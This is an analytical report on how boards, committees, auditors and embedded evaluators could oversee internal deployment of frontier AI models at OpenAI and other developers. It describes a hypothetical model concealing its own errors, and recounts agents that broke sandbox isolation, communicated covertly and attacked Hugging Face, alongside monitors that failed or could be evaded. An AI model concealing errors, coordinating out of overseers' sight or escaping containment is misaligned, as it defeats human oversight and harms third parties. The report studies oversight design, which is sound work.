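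Schuett and colleagues see an ethics board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates what others in the company already do. They warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on it. The IDOB has a more distinct role because nobody else makes its final decision, but staff might also become less careful if they expected the board to catch their mistakes.

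### Auditors who report to the directors

Internal auditors would give better information to the people who already make the decision. They would provide assurance, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* defines as evidence-backed statements that governance, risk management and controls are effective. A chief audit executive would propose a plan of audits, the board of directors would approve it, and the auditors would report their findings directly to the board.

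The paper sorts audits into three levels. Model-level audits examine what a model can do and whether the company's tests of it are valid. System-level audits check controls such as access limits, logging and monitoring. Governance-level audits cover who may approve a use, how concerns reach senior people and who can override a decision.

Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but their findings go out of date fastest, and they may not be feasible for unreleased models that change quickly. Governance arrangements change much less often, so for internal use, auditors are better able to check whether a company follows its own procedure than whether the latest version of a model is safe.

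Yearly audits may also be too infrequent. The paper puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so three new models could come out between audits. Quarterly or continuous auditing would help but would take more of the safety staff's time. A developer could keep a chief audit executive in-house and bring in outside specialists, which would let it limit access to its most sensitive information while gaining some outside credibility.

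A model-level audit can delay a release while auditors work, so auditing partly overlaps with the power to stop a release. But auditors would be most useful alongside a board that decides whether to approve a model. The IDOB, for instance, cannot easily tell whether the IDT left out an unfavorable test result or gave staff access to a model before approval, and auditors are trained to look for such problems.

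### One model under each design

Suppose a developer wants to give 300 research staff a new model that designs and runs experiments. In one evaluation, the model made errors in 40 of 200 experiments. In 12 of those 40, its working notes show that it noticed the error but didn't report it. Two other tests for concealment found nothing. The model may be scheming, or it may just write poor summaries. A board would probably see ambiguous results like these much more often than clear proof of danger.

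Under Apollo Research's plan, the 300 researchers would have to wait for the IDOB. The IDT would report all three tests, and the board could ask outside experts to repeat the worrying one. In the meantime, the board might let 20 researchers use the model for experiments whose results they could check by other means, but not to start training runs. If the model makes research a quarter faster, a two-week wait sets the work back by 0.4 weeks, or two working days. That delay is worth accepting if the concealment is real. But the case might never reach the board. If the company's tripwire for scheming required bad results in two separate tests, this model would not set it off.

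If the IDOB consisted of officials, the steps would be the same, but the company's leaders could not replace members who refused. The officials could insist on background checks for all 300 researchers, which might take much longer than repeating the test.

The Accord alone would not make the researchers wait. The team that runs the controls would record the result, and the internal team would check that someone dealt with it. The directors' committee would receive a report, perhaps weeks after Monday. It would then have to ensure that the company remedied the problem, but retraining the model, adding a second model to check its reports, or withdrawing it could all count as a remedy. To withdraw the model, the committee would need either authority from the full board or the chief executive's agreement.

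An external ethics board could act only if its contract covered internal use. Suppose it did, and the board's eleven members voted seven to four, a 64 per cent majority, against giving staff the model. If the contract let the company's nine directors override the ethics board with an equal or larger majority, at least six of them would have to vote to do so. The directors would at least have to vote on the record. The head of research could ignore the same advice from an internal ethics board.

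Internal auditors might not learn of the case until their next review. They could then establish whether the evaluation was sound, whether the result reached the person who decided, and whether that person had the authority to proceed. If they audited continuously, they might tell the directors before Monday that staff had skipped a required step. They would have no authority to decide whether 12 concealed errors in 200 experiments were too many.

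| Design | Who sits | What they see | What they can stop | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDOB with outside experts | Independent experts whom the company appoints | The IDT's report and system card, records of use, and further tests on request | An internal use before it begins; no stated procedure for withdrawing approval | Not settled; possibly the company, by disbanding the board or changing the oversight framework |
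| IDOB with officials | Members of selected government agencies | The same | The same | Not settled; presumably senior officials or a court |
| Accord committee | Independent directors | Reports from the control teams and from internal and external auditors | No stated power to stop a use; a duty to ensure remedies | The full board of directors |
| External ethics board with a binding contract | Outside members | Public information and what the company shares | Whatever the contract covers, which must include internal use | The directors, if the contract allows it; the company can also breach the contract and pay |
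| Internal ethics board | Employees | Internal documents and what colleagues tell them | Nothing by legal right | Management or the directors |
| Internal audit | A chief audit executive with staff or outside specialists | In principle all internal information, though the company may limit access | Nothing directly, though a release may have to wait for an audit | The directors, who decide what to do about the findings |

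## Bodies that already review internal deployment at AI companies

Several developers already have a group that reviews risky decisions about their models, and some of these groups have a say over internal use. Comparing them with an oversight board requires knowing whether a group's mandate covers internal use, what information it receives, whether it can stop anything, and who makes the final decision. OpenAI has answered these questions in four documents that are not fully consistent.

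### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders, has a mandate over internal use only where the *Preparedness Framework* applies, which excludes many ordinary research assistants. For a model in scope, the group receives the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports and can ask for an outside expert's opinion. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

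The group cannot stop anything itself, because its recommendations go to the chief executive or a designee, who can reject them and who also appoints its members. OpenAI wants those recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible for advisers who need executives to listen, but it also means the group starts by looking for the smallest restriction that would work, so executives may never see the case for a larger one.

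The staff who run the tests determine what the group sees. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team in July and moved senior employees to other teams. OpenAI denied this, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. On either account, the head of safety is probably best placed to notice that a new internal use needs a report.

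### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, but only the full board can reverse them. Six months later, OpenAI made stronger promises about the committee.

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected, but each agreed not to on certain conditions. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments Delaware obtained.

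Under both, the SSC belongs to the nonprofit and oversees safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". On any ordinary reading, those words include internal use, because a model that writes the company's code is deployed, still under development, or both. The SSC's mandate is therefore wider than that of the SAG, which reviews only models covered by the framework.

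The SSC's power to stop an internal use is less certain, because the only halt that either state mentions is a halt to release. Both states obtained a commitment that the SSC can require mitigation measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit release.

If the committee wanted to withdraw a research agent from all staff, both sides would have a plausible argument. The committee's lawyers could argue that withdrawal is a mitigation measure and less drastic than blocking a product. The company's lawyers could answer that the parties discussed halts but chose to write only about release, and that losing a research agent might hurt the company more than delaying a product.

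Under a second, possibly stronger commitment that California obtained, the nonprofit and the company must sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If this right applied to internal deployment, the SSC would already have the main power that Stix and colleagues want for their Internal Deployment Overseeing Board.

Two phrases in the agreement could narrow this right. The right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, so if the committee approved releases but was only told about internal models, the right may cover only releases. It also applies only to actions "relating to safety and security", and a company could describe giving a new model to its researchers as an ordinary research decision.

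The contract would probably settle both points, but OpenAI has to give it only to California's attorney general. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, still called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026) later complained that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it counts as safety and security, so outsiders do not know what the committee may approve or refuse. The campaign also asked OpenAI to release the nonprofit board's September 2024 resolution, which gives the committee its authority.

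The agreements also require directors of the company and members of the SSC to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and not shareholders' profits. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who votes to suspend a profitable internal use on safety grounds therefore does not have to justify the lost income. Directors can still argue for speed if they believe that faster research serves humanity.

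OpenAI's documents differ on who has final authority. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee makes "all final decisions", which the board can reverse. Under the agreements, the SSC can require measures that the executives do not want. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so the framework mentions neither the split into two organisations nor the committee's power to require mitigations. Executives who relied on it could believe they were entitled to accept a risk that the committee had the authority to refuse.

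The California agreement should prevail in such a conflict, since the framework is only a company policy. Both parties must consent in writing to end the agreement, and a San Francisco court hears disputes about it. The nonprofit must also notify the California Attorney General before materially changing the SSC's authority, so a chief executive cannot quietly have the committee's powers reduced. However, the nonprofit does not need the Attorney General's permission to make the change.

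On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board includes the SSC. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, and mentions none for breach of the 2025 agreement. No court has ruled on the allegations. The state is seeking injunctions, so a judge might eventually impose limits on internal testing that the SSC did not.

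### OpenAI's documents of 2026

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers internal use only in some cases. In those cases, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI does not name who gives this approval and refers readers to the older framework for details of who decides. It documents why the risk is acceptable, taking account of the SAG's recommendations "as available and appropriate". The framework mentions the SSC only as a recipient of material updates to the document.

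OpenAI (2026) said when it published the new framework that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. But the new framework has more legal force, because OpenAI can be fined under California's SB 53 for violating it. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the older one and objects that it mostly does not apply to internally deployed models, while the older one does. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the older framework covers a purely internal system mainly when the system is a large step forward or reaches the Critical level.

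In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Critical models need safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to release them, so the framework applied to Astra before its release. But OpenAI had never written the safeguards for this level. It had expected to update the framework before any model got there, and *Not For Private Gain* argues that the company improvised the safeguards instead. The SAG would have had to judge whether Astra's protections were sufficient without a written standard.

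OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. The SSC could require such monitoring as a mitigation measure without resolving the argument over the word "release". That would impose a large computing overhead without halting anything.

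The November 2026 post describes broader monitoring but weaker review requirements. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and the monitoring records would be valuable to a committee that asked for them. But the company's determinations only "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, whereas under the 2025 procedure the SAG had to receive a report on every model in scope.

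Read literally, the sentence lets a team approve a model for internal use after a review that neither body has seen, though OpenAI may have meant only that staff handle routine cases and escalate serious ones. A rule for which cases staff must escalate would help, but the post does not give one. The SSC keeps its authority under the agreements, but it can hardly refuse a deployment it has not heard about.

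### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* assigned decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for ensuring that the company designed and carried out the policy properly. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the earlier version is a useful comparison because it made a named officer part of the decision.

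Staff tested a new model and wrote a report on whether it had crossed a capability threshold. The chief executive and the officer then determined whether it had and whether the safeguards were adequate. Before going ahead with a deployment, they had to share that decision and the supporting reports with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The officer also received reports of violations and had to tell the board promptly about any that created a material risk of catastrophe.

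The policy covered internal use partly through its threshold for AI research. If a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to tighten security and make a written case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level. It would have had to make this case even if it did not release the model.

The officer had more authority than the SAG because the policy made him a decision-maker rather than an adviser. But he was less independent of the business than the SSC, since he was an employee and the other decision-maker was the head of the company.

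The board and the LTBT heard about a deployment before it went ahead, but the policy did not require their agreement. The directors could still have halted the deployment under their ordinary legal authority, whereas the trustees could warn the directors of a danger but not order a halt themselves. Anthropic also had to consult the trustees about changes to the policy, and the board approved those changes.

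Anthropic has also pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz says this pledge prompted OpenAI to make its own. Evaluators with that access could tell the directors things that the chief executive and the officer had missed or left out, but the same people would still make the decisions.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles, and its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* listed both, along with a Google compliance council, as bodies that might approve the company's response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. The list used "and/or", so outsiders could not tell which council would decide a particular case.

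The September 2025 version addresses internal use more directly by requiring a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, for large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for machine-learning research. Google DeepMind already required one before releasing a model with certain dangerous capabilities. Someone in the company's governance must find the safety case adequate before the internal deployment, which amounts to a right to approve some internal uses. But managers hold that right, and their superiors at Google can presumably overrule them.

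Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. At the highest risk level, Meta commits to stopping development and restricting access to a small number of experts. One level down, it will not release the model but may keep it available to a core research team. Meta names no separate body to review what those researchers do with the model.

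xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 assigns responsibility for particular risks to individual employees, called "risk owners". It also says that xAI might temporarily shut down a system if it learned of an imminent and serious threat, but no standing body has a duty to decide when to do so.

Developers also differ on when outsiders test a model. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, collected answers from companies. One company said that all external evaluations of scheming, situational awareness and cyber offence had come before broad internal deployment, while another said that external safety tests had come afterwards. A body reviewing internal use at the second company would have to base its decision on the company's own results.

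| Body | Mandate over internal use | What reaches it | Can it stop a use? | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG | Models covered by the *Preparedness Framework* | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | No | Chief executive or designee |
| OpenAI's SSC | "Model development and deployment" | Reports it demands, and what its chair learns from the company's board | Possibly; the contract is not public | The SSC, within the scope of its approval right |
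| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Models near a threshold, including one for AI research | Test and safeguard reports | Yes, as one of two decision-makers | The two decision-makers, unless the directors step in |
| Anthropic's LTBT (2025 policy) | No separate mandate | Decisions to deploy, before they take effect | No | The directors, some of whom it elects |
| Google DeepMind's councils (2025 frameworks) | Large-scale use of models at research thresholds | Safety cases and response plans | Yes, by withholding approval | Probably senior management |
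| Meta's leadership team (2025 framework) | Models at the two highest risk levels | Risk assessments | Yes | The leadership team |

### Who would sit on the White House Accord's committee

The Accord's fourth layer requires an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee each signatory's controls and audits. In November 2026 OpenAI presented its agreements with four outside assessors as support for its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements concern the third layer, independent assessment. The article does not mention a board committee.

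OpenAI has two plausible candidates. The SSC has the relevant experience and at least some power to stop things, but it belongs to the Foundation's board, and the Accord may mean the board of the company that trains the models. The agreement with the California Attorney General requires that company to have its own Audit and Risk Committee, made up solely of independent directors. If OpenAI chose this committee, auditors' findings would go first to directors with no special authority over models, and the SSC might receive them second-hand. A rule that both committees get every report would avoid this.

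None of the bodies described above at Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI fits the fourth layer. Google DeepMind's councils and Meta's leadership team consist of managers, xAI's risk owners are employees, and the LTBT is outside Anthropic's board. To fill that layer, these companies need a committee of directors, which could be an existing audit or risk committee or a new one. Whoever drafts the committee's terms of reference has to decide whether "deployment" includes internal use, and could state the decision in one sentence.

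### Extending a body or creating one

A company that wants oversight of internal deployment can widen the mandate of an existing body, set up a subgroup within it, or create a new board.

Widening an existing mandate is the quickest option. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board could amend the resolution behind the Safety and Security Committee's authority so that it refers to halting "the release or internal use" of a model, and could add evaluations like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The Foundation and the company would make the same change to their contract and send it to California's attorney general. The committee would keep its legal standing and its knowledge of the company, and could use what it learned from a model's months of internal use when deciding on its release.

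Reviewing internal deployment would add a lot of work. Suppose a committee reviews 12 releases a year, and the company also runs four internal models whose permissions each change significantly every two weeks. Reviewing every change would add 104 decisions a year. These figures are invented, but the ratio of internal changes to releases probably rises as companies automate more of their research. Directors with other jobs would either approve the changes in batches without reading much or delay everyone. Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that the SSC's part-time members have enough support even for their current work.

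A committee can reduce its workload by approving types of use in advance. It might let staff give any approved model access to a test database but require a vote before a model can start training runs. Someone would still have to notice when a use fell outside the approved types. The committee would also tend to put off reviews of internal use in favor of releases, which have launch dates and impatient customers.

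A subcommittee of the SSC could give internal deployment more attention. Delaware law generally allows a committee of directors to delegate its powers to a subcommittee of its members, so two or three SSC members could handle internal deployment and meet every week. They would make decisions faster and come to know the systems well. But a subcommittee of two cannot outvote a mistaken member, and it may be unable to act when one member is ill or has a conflict of interest. The SSC can also take back the delegated power after a decision it dislikes.

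A company could instead put the subgroup inside a staff body such as the SAG. Its members would understand the models better than most directors and could review permissions daily. They would do much the same job as Apollo Research's proposed Internal Deployment Team, and executives could likewise reject their advice. Adding outside experts would improve the advice of either kind of subgroup, but those experts could not vote on a directors' committee. People outside the company might then think the group more independent than it was.

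A new board's mandate could be written specifically for internal use. It could cover evaluations, models that supervise other models, and changes in permissions, none of which fits easily into rules designed for product launches. The board's members would have no past approvals to defend. The company could choose them for this work, whereas directors also have to understand finance and the rest of the business.

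A new board would also take longest to become useful. It would need a source of legal authority, secure access to confidential systems, and staff who could find out what was running. At a company like OpenAI, it would often review the same model as the existing Safety and Security Committee (SSC). If the new board refused to let researchers use a model that the SSC had approved for customers, the company would need to know whose decision counted. Requiring both to agree would be safest, but executives would face two sets of questions and might try the more lenient body first.

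These drawbacks affect companies differently. OpenAI has a committee with a broad mandate and some legal protection, so it would gain most from making clear that the mandate includes halting internal use, and perhaps from giving the work to a subcommittee. A new board would add little there until the company had shown that the existing committee could not do the job. Where only managers review internal use, as at Google DeepMind and Meta under their 2025 frameworks, widening the managers' mandate would bring more models under review but leave management in control. Those companies have to assign the Accord's oversight to a committee of directors anyway. They could give that committee authority over internal deployment in its founding resolution, before anyone is anxious to keep a particular model running.

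## What the board is entitled to know

Board members can halt only the uses that they have heard about. Their information rights can take three forms, which differ in who chooses what reaches them:

- A right to be told obliges staff to report certain events without waiting for a question. Whoever wrote the rule chose the events, and staff decide whether something that has happened counts as one.
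- A right to ask obliges staff to answer. Members choose the subject, and staff choose what goes into the answer.
- A right to look lets members, or someone they send, examine records and systems and talk to employees. They choose both the subject and the evidence.

If staff must report "serious" incidents to the board, they have to judge seriousness, often before they understand what has happened. A more specific rule leaves them much less to judge, such as a requirement to report within a day any communication between AI agents that the company meant to keep apart. The board's right to ask questions also needs a deadline for answers and a short list of grounds for refusing to answer.

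OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already asks questions before releases. According to Not For Private Gain, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had many times requested more information before its final review of a model, and that this had delayed the model. A company waiting for permission to release a model has a strong reason to answer quickly. When an internal use is already under way, a slow answer doesn't hold the company up, so it has less reason to answer quickly unless the board can suspend the use until it gets a reply.

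### What Apollo Research would give its board

Stix and colleagues would give their oversight board (the IDOB) part of each right, though much of its information would come through the company's own testing team (the IDT).

| Right | What the IDOB would get | How a problem could still escape it |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | The IDT's report and system card before a use begins, later updates from the team, and concerns that employees raise through an anonymous channel | The IDT thinks the problem too small to report, and employees stay silent |
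| To ask | Further tests, further information and advice from outside experts | No member thinks of the right question |
| To look | Reviews of how people and AI systems use the model, audits of their permissions, logs and dashboards, and outside assessment | The records are incomplete, or nobody has time to read them |

The right to see a dashboard gives board members less access than it seems to, because a dashboard shows only what its designers chose to display. Raw logs leave out less but are far harder to read. For part-time members, an audit of permissions may be the best use of an afternoon, because they only need the access system's own records to see what each person and AI system can do.

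Outside assessment could fall under either of the last two rights, depending on who directs it. An assessor who pursues the board's questions without restriction is looking on the board's behalf. If the company picks the questions and the documents, the board gets a better-informed version of what the company would have told it anyway.

### The Hugging Face incident, date by date

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how these rights might work when nobody yet knows that an incident is under way. Not For Private Gain, which is a critic of OpenAI, has put together a chronology that rests largely on the company's own disclosures:

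- **12 May 2026.** Agents in separate sandboxes began to exchange messages on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed the exchanges that month but did not understand their significance.
- **27 June.** Staff who were responding to suspicious agent activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
- **4 July.** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board as a side effect, and three days later the agents found another way to communicate.
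- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.
- **The weekend of 11 July.** About 700 of some 1,200 agents attacked Hugging Face. They stole credentials, copied private code and carried out more than 17,000 separate actions.
- **21 July.** OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. It had taken about a week to realise this, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

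In May, a duty to report serious incidents would probably have produced no report to an oversight board, because the people who saw the messages did not think they were serious. A duty to report any contact between isolated agents would have produced one at least five weeks before the attack. A right to ask questions would have helped only if members asked the same question at every meeting, such as what agents had recently done that nobody could explain.

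The agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 24 working days to go through them all. But an inspector who had a right to look, and who knew that the agents were meant to be isolated from each other, could have learned from any one message that the isolation had failed. Finding where the agents were communicating would have been harder.

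By 27 June, however, staff had considered stopping the evaluation and had advised against it. A company could require staff to tell the board about every such decision. They could follow this rule without recognising the danger, because they would only have to notice that they had made a decision. The rule would have given a board two weeks' warning, and members could then have asked who made the judgement, on what evidence, and whether monitoring was working. OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

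The server crash on 4 July was hard to miss. A rule requiring companies to tell the oversight board before resuming a test after such a failure would have applied by 7 July, and the board could then have asked for evidence that the repair addressed the cause. But the rebuild had already wiped the message board, which made a right to inspect records less useful. Inspectors also need staff to have a duty to preserve records, at least until someone has copied them.

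Once the attack began, none of the three rights would have helped much. No monitor had raised an alert for staff to pass on, and the attack moved too fast for a board that needs time to meet. The board would probably have found out about it from Hugging Face, as OpenAI did.

The public record does not show what the SSC knew on each of these dates. Not For Private Gain says it is unclear whether the committee had heard of the earlier sandbox failures or played any part in the decisions. The only involvement it reports is that OpenAI later gave the committee oversight of the investigation. How to improve the committee depends on what it knew. If nobody told it, OpenAI needs better reporting rules. If it knew by 27 June and let the evaluation continue, more information would not have helped, and the fault lies in its powers or its judgement.

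These dates also stand out because we now know what happened later. According to ITPro, California's lawsuit alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and one OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". A board that received 80 such notices might have spent only a few minutes on the one from 27 June. It would have needed its own technical staff to identify which notices required follow-up.

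### Employees as a source

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to The New York Times' reporting in DT Next. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. Workers also told the newspaper that they had raised similar concerns for months and that managers had dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly.

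OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its account warrants some caution, but its reporters saw the emails themselves.

The two employees had identified a weakness that turned out to matter, and they had told people who could fix it but who also had a release date to meet. The board could have discovered the exchange through its own rights only if a member had happened to ask about monitoring. The quarterly summaries that California requires for directors might not have included it either, because an ordinary email to an executive may not count as a report through the anonymous channel.

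A board could close this gap by requiring executives to forward any written safety warning along with their reply. The reply may be more useful than the warning, because members cannot easily judge whether monitoring is adequate but can recognise when an executive has discussed only the schedule. But members would receive many warnings that come to nothing, and executives might start answering in person to avoid leaving a record.

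In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI's ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. A week after the dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni used *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to give their side to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council.

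The researchers deny acting outside their job mandates. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, during the investigation. They say he followed OpenAI's policies at the time, while the company was still writing new ones. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and discussing this with board members and senior executives. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Jasmine Wang still had access to an executive's email because the IT department had not removed it when she asked. They write that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. They also deny leaking a story about model designs to the press.

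An outsider can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company with valuable secrets has to enforce some limits on what employees share. But the researchers' main worry doesn't depend on who is right about their own cases. They write that colleagues can no longer tell which conduct is safe, and they ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An engineer who is unsure whether a conversation could get her fired will probably avoid it, even if the rules allow it.

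The letter reached the SSC only after the employees who wrote it had lost their jobs and their access to OpenAI's systems. A board that relies on employees for information could insist that the company notify it before dismissing anyone who works on safety, and that the notice include the company's reasons and the employee's answer. The company could still dismiss safety staff, but board members could check whether it was removing one of their sources, and employees would know that someone outside management would check.

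### What OpenAI promised outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have ongoing, employee-like access to OpenAI. That would have come close to a right to look, though evaluators and not a board would have held it. Two months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it studies | Does OpenAI pay it? |
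|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Yes |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers | Yes |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | No |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No |

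Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) reports the payment terms, adding that METR and Transluce may accept computing credits. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. The two have not yet agreed on a second study of whether OpenAI's monitors work.

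Apollo's team will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The team can see code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

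Apollo faces stricter rules on talking to OpenAI staff than an employee would. It may speak to people on an approved list that OpenAI draws up. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Staff use Slack to tell each other what has gone wrong, often before anyone writes a report.

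Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in March. If Apollo has the logs for March, it can verify the claim and publish it. If March falls outside the agreed period, Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the findings, but readers may not learn what was left out.

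OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. It listed this in September among seven principles for outside assessors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Delaying publication is ordinary practice for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

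These terms fall short of September's promise by any normal reading. An employee stays for more than a few months, can talk to colleagues without being on a list, and reads internal messages. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual members of a team as well. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, and Korbak had just lost his job at the company, but the published terms support their main complaint.

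OpenAI calls its present arrangements with evaluators "deep access", and they are deeper than its earlier ones. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked through a remote connection under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what it published. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

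As Mowshowitz points out, nobody in the pilots is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well the company's tests capture behaviour such as deception. In a longer study that it and OpenAI plan for early 2027, Transluce would also examine how results inform decisions to release a model, though the decision of 27 June did not concern a release.

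### What access achieves without a power to halt

An earlier pilot gives some idea of what outsiders can accomplish without the authority to stop anything. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its monitoring system. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several flaws, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

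OpenAI said that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. Two people with good access and no authority therefore improved the company's defences in three weeks, though they had not verified the repairs. This presumably worked because OpenAI wanted to know about the flaws and could fix them without giving up anything it valued. A flaw that the company could fix only by withdrawing a model from its researchers would be a much harder test of access without authority.

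In the same pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while outsiders got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The two organisations could not disclose the redactions on their own authority. Infobae reports that in the November pilots, the SSC will have access to the full reports and can talk directly to the evaluators. The SSC can therefore see findings that OpenAI removes from the public version, and it has some power to act on them.

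This may be the most valuable term in the agreements for a board. The committee has no publicly known research staff, but for a few months it can question evaluators who have examined the models. Apollo's problem with attestations also matters less here, because it concerns publication. However, the evaluators cannot tell the committee what OpenAI withheld from them, and the committee would need a way to have them examine anything outside the agreed scope.

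If a team had been working on Apollo's terms on 27 June, its agreed questions might not have covered a cybersecurity evaluation, and the staff who advised against stopping it might not have been on the approved list. If the team had found out anyway, it could have told the SSC if it thought the matter too urgent to wait for its report. But an evaluator who is there to write a study may not see giving urgent warnings as part of the job.

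*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends clear escalation mechanisms for when evaluators find an urgent danger. In practice the agreement would have to name the person they must tell and set a deadline. The paper also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It lists three subjects to cover first: the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's pilots are mostly about alignment and monitoring. None focuses mainly on permissions and security controls, although the summer's incident was a failure of containment.

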